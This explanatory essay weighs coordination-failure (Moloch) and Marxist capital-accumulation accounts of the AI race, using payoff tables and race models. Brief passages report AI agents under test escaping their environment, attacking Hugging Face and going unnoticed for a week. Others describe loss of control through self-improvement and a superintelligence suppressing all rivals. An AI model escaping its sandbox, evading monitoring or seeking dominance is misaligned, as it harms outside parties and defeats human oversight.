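# Coordination Failure and Capitalism as Explanations of the AI Race

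## The AI race and the two explanations offered for it

The AI race is the competition among companies, some backed by governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Many people who work on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems under human control, believe that the systems are advancing faster than the work needed to make them safe. They usually explain the speed as a coordination failure, a situation in which every participant would prefer another available outcome but none can reach it alone. In this account, each developer would slow down if the others did, but none can risk going first. People often call this kind of trap "Moloch", a name the blogger Scott Alexander borrowed in 2014 from a god of child sacrifice.

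Critics on the left argue instead that companies race because they depend on profit and have to keep growing, and that talk of Moloch hides who gains from the race and who has the power to stop it. The choice of explanation matters in practice because someone who blames a coordination failure will mostly look for agreements among developers, while someone who blames capital will ask who owns the developers.

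### Who is racing

The AI industry calls the most capable current models "the frontier" and the organisations that build them frontier developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google as the three companies in real contention at the frontier in late November 2026. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build their own models.

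Gul's list of Chinese developers is longer and more unusual. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai was spun out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain model families. These companies compete as hard with one another as with the Americans.

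How far Chinese developers trail depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score of 337. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between their internal models could be wider or narrower than 93 days.

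Few observers think the American lead over China is safe. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile", even though American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China.

### Speed at the cost of safety

In AI safety, "race" has a narrower meaning than competition. It refers to developers sacrificing safety work for speed. That work includes testing a model before release, monitoring what it does, building sealed environments to test it in, and finding out whether it pursues the goals its makers intended. All of this takes staff, computing power and, above all, time. A developer that adds three months of testing releases three months later, and that delay is about as long as the lead that Raschka measured.

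In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 AI agents (programs that act by themselves over many steps) took part, and that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. The immediate damage was limited, but according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, observers regard the incident as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

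Forlini attributes OpenAI's ignorance to inadequate monitoring. The incident alone does not show whether competitive haste explains the inadequate monitoring. It does illustrate what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the choice that caused it. Hugging Face bore much of the cost of the test but had no part in the decision to run it.

The larger fears follow the same pattern. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes how AI systems could speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Martin argues that if the models become more capable than the people who train them, those people lose the ability to control the models. The harm would then fall on everyone, including the great majority who have no say in any AI company.

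A hypothetical example shows how an externality distorts a decision. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns a company $10 billion and raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times what the company earns. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, say $1 trillion, so its own expected cost is $1 billion and releasing early is in its financial interest.

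That calculation doesn't involve rivals, so a monopolist would reason the same way. A coordination failure harms the participants, who would all prefer another outcome, whereas an externality harms outsiders and can leave the participants content. People who write about the AI race often conflate the two, perhaps because a big enough catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Two games that developers might be playing

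The usual formal model of the coordination account is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose developers A and B each choose to race or to slow down. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
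|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing alone to the prize. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and falling behind, and 2 by racing too. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race. Each gets 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing. This can happen even if neither developer is greedy or stupid, and neither can improve the outcome alone.

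The reward for racing past a rival who has slowed might fall from 4 to 2 if a developer believed that a hurried victory would leave it with a system it could not control.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race, since 2 is more than 1. But if B slows, A should slow too, since 3 is now more than 2. This is an assurance game, in which cooperating is each player's best move if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. The developers can still get stuck at 2 and 2 if each doubts that the other will slow, but 3 and 3 is now stable too.

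Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will slow. In the second table, slowing gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while racing always gives 2. Slowing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half, and racing is better when A's doubt puts *p* below that. If falling behind is worse than the table allows, worth 0 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 2 + 2*p* for racing, which beats slowing by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so A does better to race even if it is certain that B will slow. Only a change to the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement, can make slowing the better choice there.

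Writers on AI often blur this difference. Martin thinks that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. A wish for assurance fits the second table better than the first. If executives really were in a strict prisoner's dilemma, they would exploit a rival's credible promise to slow, and they would want an enforceable contract. Which game they are in depends on what they believe a reckless victory is worth. Outsiders cannot easily infer this from their behaviour, because a developer who expects others to race will race in either game. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported calls for a slower pace from the heads of the biggest American labs. The usual objection was that China would use the time to catch up, which also assumes that others will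 race and so fits either game.

The tables have only two players, but the actual race has dozens. A multipolar trap is a coordination failure among many rivals in which whoever keeps a shared value loses to whoever sacrifices it. Adding rivals is enough to make the trap worse. If ten rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a bargain, independently of one another, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 35 per cent.

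### Profit as a wish and growth as a condition

Such a table takes the payoffs as given. The left's explanation of the race starts with why racing ahead is worth 4 and why the payoff for falling behind is so low.

Profit is the income a firm has left after its costs. The profit motive is people's desire for more profit. It is stronger in some owners and managers than in others, and some will give up a good deal of profit for safety or a quiet life.

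Capital accumulation is the reinvestment of profit to make more profit. Suppose two firms each have capital worth 100 and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One owner spends the profit every year, while the other puts it back into the business. After ten years the first firm still has 100 and the second has about 259. The second can now buy better machines, sell more cheaply and take the first one's customers. The first owner, who only wanted a steady income, loses it. Marx called this kind of pressure the coercive laws of competition, which force each capitalist to reinvest, expand and cut costs to survive, whatever his own wishes.

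The argument is that if an AI developer declined to pay for the next, larger model, it would be selling last year's model against its rivals' new ones, and would lose the revenue that pays for all its research, including safety research.

The distinction between a wish and a condition tells us what to expect if a cautious chief executive replaces a greedy one. The company slows down if greed was driving it, but if the compulsion is real, the new executive either speeds up again or runs a shrinking firm until the owners find someone else. Martin writes that even executives who sincerely want to slow down face a market reaction that pushes them the other way, and AI shares did fall in the week when the calls for restraint came out. This evidence lies somewhere between the two cases. The market certainly puts pressure on executives, but a company can survive a fall in its share price, and a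 compulsion in Marx's sense would have to be stronger.

Described this way, the compulsion to accumulate looks much like a multipolar trap. Each firm would be content to grow more slowly if all the others did, but a firm that slows down alone goes out of business. This raises the question of what the two sides disagree about.

### Carrigan's complaint and the standard reply

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave an interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman within hours of the institute's call for a six-month halt to the training of the largest AI models. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a written summary of the interview, Tegmark did not see safety research keeping up with AI and thought a coordinated global pause was the only chance to fix this. Asked why people race towards their own destruction, he answered that Moloch tricks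 them into it, and that even though they see the trick, "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

This exasperated the sociologist Mark Carrigan. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, he objects that Tegmark could have explained competition between capitalist firms with political economy, or even orthodox economics, but used a figure from folklore instead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work.) Carrigan grants that Tegmark sometimes uses "Moloch" as little more than a synonym for capitalist competition. At other times, he says, Tegmark talks as if Moloch were a real force in the world, and so attributes the destructive motives of particular people to a demon.

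The first half of this complaint is overstated. Tegmark did bring up capitalism. Daily Kos' *If you worry about Late Capitalism worry about AI* quotes him as saying that the Moloch he meant is "exactly the capitalist Moloch", and that the economy has optimised for profit alone. He argues that steering hard towards a single goal goes well at first and badly later, for markets as for machines. Carrigan's second charge still holds, that if nobody has a choice, nobody is responsible, and the people who run the companies are victims along with everyone else.

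The standard reply comes from LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of the AI safety community took shape. Posters there grant that capitalism produces many such traps, but they see it as one case of a wider problem. They argue that rival socialist states would fall into the same trap, and that a communist world government would too if researchers and officials still competed for its funds and favour. Some also suspect that writers who blame only capitalism want to use the fear of AI to promote a cause they already supported.

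This reply's claim about socialist states is empirical and could be wrong. It also doesn't settle who is responsible, because people would give the orders in a socialist coordination trap too, and it doesn't show that every system would race equally fast. A milder critic of capitalism can concede that socialism would also have built AGI, but later. This concedes very little if the danger is that safety work runs out of time, because a later AGI would leave more time for that work.

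Defenders of the Moloch explanation and critics of capital therefore agree on much of the picture. Both describe rivals under pressure, many of whom say they do not want the result. They disagree about what creates the pressure, whether it would continue without private ownership, and whether anyone in particular should be held responsible for it. Is this a disagreement about facts, which evidence could help settle, or only about words and blame?

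## The race as a game between developers

The coordination account comes in two forms, a parable and a family of mathematical models. The models support only part of what the parable suggests, though people tend to conflate the two.

### Meditations on Moloch

In the second part of "Howl", written in 1955, Allen Ginsberg describes Moloch as a god whose blood is running money and whose fingers are armies. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, uses the god to answer the question of who is responsible when people hate much about their society yet keep it going themselves. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists. He pictures the system as an agent to make clear that there is no agent, only people responding to incentives that nobody designed. Carrigan's complaint about folklore therefore doesn't apply to him, but the complaint about blame does.

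One of his fourteen examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none makes any money. If every owner runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a filter saves its own owner only $1, so the first owner to switch his off earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The others then switch theirs off too, until every farm is earning nothing again.

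The lake is a multipolar trap. Whoever sacrifices the shared value gets ahead only until the others follow, and then they are all in the same relative position as before but have lost what they gave up. Alexander imagines rats on a crowded island that stop making art because rats that forage instead leave more offspring. He also imagines a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because a rival who paid less would undercut him.

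Alexander finds four things that have kept these traps from making the world much worse. Spare resources allow luxuries for a while, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds whatever finds it. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since slaves who never eat or sleep do little work. Competition often rewards pleasing people. A coffee plantation, for example, needs customers and workers who are willing to come back. And people coordinate, through laws, guilds and religions, or just by shunning cheats. He expects technology to erode the first three. The owner of a coffee-picking robot, for example, no longer has to please any pickers. Coordination works only while the people coordinating have most of the force on their side.

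Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of Moloch but not quite the same thing, though many readers equate the two. A commenter on Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* (2025), for example, recommends a lecture by the novelist Russell Banks titled *Feeding Moloch: The Sacrifice of Children on the Altar of Capitalism*. Several of Alexander's examples don't require capitalism. Countries arm because their neighbours arm, tumour cells multiply at the body's expense, and scientists stick with weak statistics because stricter methods would yield fewer striking results. He credits Marx, whom he admits to knowing very little about, with seeing that competition rather than greed drives the factory owner.

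An account general enough to put the manufacturer and the tumour cell in the same kind of position does not explain why the manufacturer's rivals compete so hard, who keeps the profit, or what a change in the law could do.

His essay, which gave AI safety its word for the race, also contains an argument for winning it. He writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden with a single gardener, who has already won every competition and is free to care about something else. He considers a monarch for the role, but even a well-run country has to compete with its neighbours, and a monarch has to compete with his own generals. His remedy is therefore a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that shares human values and gets so far ahead that it can suppress all rivals for good. He thinks that several such systems arriving together would be a disaster. A developer who agreed would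 have a reason to be careful and also a reason to make sure that nobody worse came first.

### How selfish the players have to be

A post on the blog Nintil examines Alexander's essay almost line by line and concludes that he seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that many of his traps would not hold if they were 95 per cent selfish. In one of Alexander's examples, everyone in a country must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone obeys the rule despite hating it. The post argues that somebody would raise the subject over dinner, his family would not kill him for it, and the agreement to ignore the rule would spread between households.

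Some of the reply's evidence is stronger. Real prisoners often cooperate when experimenters put them in a prisoner's dilemma, and most dilemmas outside the laboratory repeat, which gives people a reason to keep their word. Companies also find ways to cooperate. In March 2000 PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, which had been exhausting themselves competing with each other, agreed to merge on equal terms. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, facing a shrinking market, formed a cartel to cut production in an orderly way.

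The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards also ask whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of the anthropologist Joe Henrich and the economist Robert Frank. Both have written about how norms and emotions lead people to cooperate when purely selfish people would not.

The blogger at Nintil also thinks that several of the examples aren't traps. Owners of unsafe sweatshops may not care much about their workers, and corporations are happy to receive subsidies. The left makes a similar complaint about Moloch, although the blogger defends free markets.

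Much of this may not carry over to AI. People keep promises in repeated games because cheating would lose them future cooperation, but a developer who believes that the lead will be permanent doesn't expect to need its rivals' cooperation later. Developers could still merge, and they could form cartels if competition law allowed it. Still, the reply does establish that competition among selfish parties isn't enough to prove a trap, which must be demonstrated case by case.

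### Whose losses count

A 2026 post on LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how dangerous a reckless victory has to be before the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control, *D* the size of the loss if it escapes control, and *q* the probability that it does. If both sides pause, nothing changes, so each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses gets, on average,

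(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

If the risk of catastrophe, *q*, is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe, building is the better choice even against a rival who pauses. Above that threshold, the game is an assurance game. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should want a mutual pause once the risk passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

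The formula gives very different thresholds for different people in the same company. Suppose that the prize is $10 trillion and the company is now worth $1 trillion, which is the most its shareholders can lose. Their threshold is then 10/11, or 91 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, an even race between two such companies is worth about $4 trillion to each on average, while a joint pause adds nothing, so the race is a good bet for the shareholders and they face no dilemma. The chief executive, who would die with everybody else, might reasonably put the threshold at 1 per cent, so the same race can be an assurance game for the people who run the companies.

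*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the usual prisoner's dilemma payoff table, then objects that racing raises several risks, that people overrate the gains from winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. A payoff table leaves out this last effect because it compares A's options while holding B's choice fixed. If B is watching A and responding, A may really be choosing between both racing and both slowing.

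### Giving up safety to win

In a two-by-two table a developer either races or doesn't, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. With probability equal to the winner's *s*, the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

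In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s* and one considers cutting its own by a small amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay fully safe if that figure is above 1.

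Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
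| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them in every column of the table. Less intuitively, it is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut its precautions to what the gap allows. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the level of enmity.

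Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous. It makes the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

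Enmity can be high without any ill will. For a company, the value of a rival's success is whatever the company can still earn after losing. If the winner takes the whole market, the loser earns almost nothing, so *e* is close to 1 even between friends. Two laboratories with the same owner would have an *e* near 0. The level of enmity, which the model takes as an input, therefore depends partly on who owns the laboratories.

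### More firms, more danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of precautions is that a team loses ground to its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

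They also find that a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, and that firms keep racing above that level even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

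In a hypothetical race, ten equal firms are each worth 200 today. AGI would bring the winner 100 if it went well, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it destroys all ten firms. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), so all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if the other nine are going ahead, a firm that stays out expects to lose 80. A firm that joins faces the same risk but also has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 60, which cuts its expected loss to 74, so it joins. This is a coordination failure in the full sense, and a binding agreement not to build AGI would make every firm in it richer.

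Treating the race as a game also explains some behaviour that otherwise looks like hypocrisy. Executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on the race may want common rules so that they no longer have to keep pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes help itself by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals' best response is to slow down too.

The finding that more competitors make the race more dangerous counts against breaking up the big companies to make it safer. It isn't a simple argument for monopoly, though, because the danger also depends on how much each firm can spend. In the same model, a bigger budget for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If a breakup also scared off investors, the smaller budgets would add to the danger in a market with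 few firms and reduce it in a market with many.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that no catastrophe is large enough to deter anybody. The risk term appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy first. This conclusion follows if somebody is going to deploy anyway. In the example above, the expected loss of 80 is the same for both choices, so only the 6 affects the decision. But the loss wouldn't cancel out for a developer whose own restraint made the catastrophe less likely, such as a clear leader or one of two firms watching each other.

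### Two firms and a moving safety line

The economists Fudenberg and Koh model that position in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In the models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues, each team decides only once, but actual developers can speed up or slow down at any time in response to one another. Fudenberg and Koh wrote after Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. They wanted to know when profit-maximising firms would do this without a government making them.

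Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or public preparedness, advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, which the firms can't influence. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the probability per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold and can grow with distance beyond it. A pause doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

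A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. When both firms advance equally, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may continue to a chosen distance above the safety line and then stops until its rival or the line reaches it. Firms that are level race up to the line and then move along with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause, but if they are far above it, they race forever because they would lose too much by waiting. The pacing profile may therefore do nothing to slow the race if AI is already far ahead of safety, even though it works well when firms start at the line.

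The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, which follow from what a firm gives up by slowing down. When two firms are side by side on the safety line, a firm that slows alone from speed 1 to speed *g* loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)*β* of that back, so it loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In return the hazard disappears.

If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), slowing isn't worth the cost even when both firms do it, and no equilibrium of the kind they study has the firms pacing for ever. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing pays even for a firm that does it alone, so racing for ever is no longer stable and pacing is. Between the cutoffs slowing pays only if the rival joins in, and both patterns are stable. (When the hazard rises with distance, a single "effective" hazard, which summarises the whole racing path,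 takes its place in these comparisons.)

Between the cutoffs, the race is an assurance game. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers waiting for a rival that will race whatever happens. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits and then resumes, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make it race, though both firms would have done better if both had paced.

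The width of this middle band is (1 − *g*)*β*, where *β* measures how much each firm's progress hurts the other, so there would be no trap if rivals did each other no harm. The Moloch account describes this part of the race, which in the model can exist even among firms that understand their position perfectly.

### The firms' own arithmetic

Suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance above the line, and measure time in years. Let the discount rate *r*, the rate at which firms mark down future profit, be 0.3, let joint progress raise each firm's profit at a net rate *α* − *β* of 0.2, and let safety advance at *g* = 0.5. Two firms that pace along the safety line for ever each get

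1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5,

that is, five times their current annual profit. Two firms that race for ever, starting from the line, each get

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + hazard) = 1/(0.1 + hazard).

The lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The upper cutoff depends only on *α*, and is 0.25 when *α* is 0.5.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years if both race | Joint pacing | Joint racing | What is stable |
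|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 5 | 6.67 | racing |
| 0.15 | 78% | 5 | 4 | racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 95% | 5 | 2.5 | pacing |

At a hazard of 0.15 the firms are trapped in a race that leaves each with a fifth less value than if both paced. They can escape if each expects the other to pace and can see whether it does. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat to race forever once either firm stops pacing is enough to keep both pacing.

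Secrecy weakens that threat. Developers keep some of their best models private for a time, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. A firm that cheats during the lag builds up a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same top speed. With the numbers above and a lag of *L* years, cheating is worth 10 − 6*e*^(−0.1*L*), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. This is 4 with no lag, less than the 5 from pacing, but it passes 5 when the lag reaches about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.12, nearer the cutoff, about eight months of secrecy is enough to make cheating the better choice. With a longer lag, each firm still prefers joint pacing to joint racing but does better by cheating, so the assurance game becomes very like a prisoner's dilemma. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies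 would help by shortening the lag.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, in which information adds to the danger. The results differ because teams in that model make only one decision, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them more afraid of losing. In a continuing game, the same knowledge lets a firm notice when a rival cheats and respond. Developers now release models every few months, so the continuing game looks closer to their situation. But it assumes that an AI model creates risk only once its maker deploys it, which looks wrong, because OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

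Cooperation between the firms also does not guarantee safety. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions that the numbers in the second row satisfy, both firms can earn more than they would from pacing by taking turns at risky development while the other holds back. Such an agreement would benefit the firms but leave everyone else to bear the risk.

In the first row, a hazard of 0.05 gives a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, but the firms still prefer racing to pacing, by 6.67 to 5. There is no trap, because neither firm would want to sign an agreement to slow down. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because at this hazard no agreement to pace can hold, however short the lag. More patient shareholders wouldn't help either, because the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison when the hazard is constant. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the harm below a hazard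 of 0.1 is an externality and not a coordination failure between them.

The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025) does not cover this case. It treats competition between firms over working hours and the race to build AI as a single game, and defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions. One condition is that every player would do better if all of them held back. Humanity would do better if the firms in the first row held back, but humanity isn't a player.

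The firms would choose differently if their payoffs changed. Suppose a disaster also caused a firm's owners an additional loss equivalent to *K* years of current profit, because they were liable, say, or cared about other people. At a hazard of 0.05, joint racing would then be worth (1 − 0.05*K*)/0.15, which falls below 5 once *K* is greater than 5. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that they leave out concern for other people and that any such concern would make pacing easier. Faster safety research would also favor pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing along the line is worth 7.14, more than the 6.67 from racing, because the firms can now grow quickly without crossing the line.

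These results depend on invented parameters. Nobody knows the real hazard or whether profits follow such a simple formula, so the cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.25 are not estimates. The gap between them is more robust because it follows from the difference between slowing alone and slowing together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction, dividing the incentive to race into impatience for profit, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest with its rivals.

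The players in the model don't have to be companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between those two countries as a series of games. For companies, though, *α* − *β* is the rate at which AI progress adds to the whole industry's profits. If it were zero, the lower cutoff would also be zero, and the firms would prefer pacing at any hazard, however small. The larger it is, the more hazard they will accept without any rival forcing them to. Its size depends on what customers will pay for better models and on the returns investors expect.

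## Profit, investment and the compulsion to grow

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms want as much profit growth as they can get. Marx tried to explain why business owners always want more profit, and why even an owner who had enough couldn't stop pursuing it.

### Marx on why capitalists reinvest

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx contrasts two uses of money. A weaver who sells linen and spends the money on a Bible has what he wanted, so the exchange is finished. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends up with more money, and he has the same reason to lay out the £110 as he had to lay out the £100. Marx writes the merchant's circuit as M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities that are then sold for more money. The merchant may stop for other reasons, such as tiredness, but no sum of money would complete his aim of making more.

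People can resist that motive, but the compulsion to grow comes from rivals. In another of Marx's examples, a manufacturer spends 6 pence on materials and 5 pence on wages for each article, and sells it for 12. He then finds a method that lets the same workers make twice as much, which cuts wages to 2½ pence an article. To sell the extra output, he lowers his price to 10 pence and takes customers from his competitors. They adopt the method too, and the price falls to 9.

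| | Cost of an article | Price | Articles a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One manufacturer uses the new method | 8½ | 10 | 24 | 36 |
| Everyone uses the new method | 8½ | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| One manufacturer keeps the old method | 11 | 9 | 12 | −24 |

The innovator triples his profit until the others catch up, and then everybody earns 12 pence a day again. A manufacturer who was happy with his old business loses 24 pence a day until he changes over or closes. Competition, Marx writes, "compels him to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it".

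This resembles Alexander's fish farms, except that the fish farmers all end up poorer. Marx thought that capitalists gain as a class, because they can pay lower wages once the goods workers buy become cheaper. The workers' share of the product shrinks, and workers have no say in which production method is used.

New methods often cost more than a firm can pay from its own profits. Marx remarks that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to save enough to build them. Joint-stock companies, which pool the money of many shareholders, raised the money almost at once. But a company that builds with other people's money has to repay them out of future growth.

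Some manufacturers complained of competition themselves. In 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, among them Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the hours, but wrote that no agreement among manufacturers could shorten them. Marx cites the petition as evidence that the hours didn't depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. Some AI executives similarly ask for common rules while they race.

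The philosopher Søren Mau gives a modern version in *Mute Compulsion* (2023), named after Marx's phrase for the pressure on workers who own nothing but their ability to work. Nobody has to threaten or deceive them, because they need wages to live. Mau argues that capital holds power mainly by controlling what people need to live and work, and that competition brings capitalists under the same power. He follows Marx in holding that competition enforces the drive to accumulate but doesn't create it. If competition created the drive, a developer with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, but if the drive comes from the circuit M–C–M′, a monopolist's investors would still want a profit.

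### What the developers have promised to pay

AI developers need outside money much as the railways did. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Mills adds that frontier developers will have to make a profit on that investment, which means outpacing their competitors. Even Google, with its huge advertising income, planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026).

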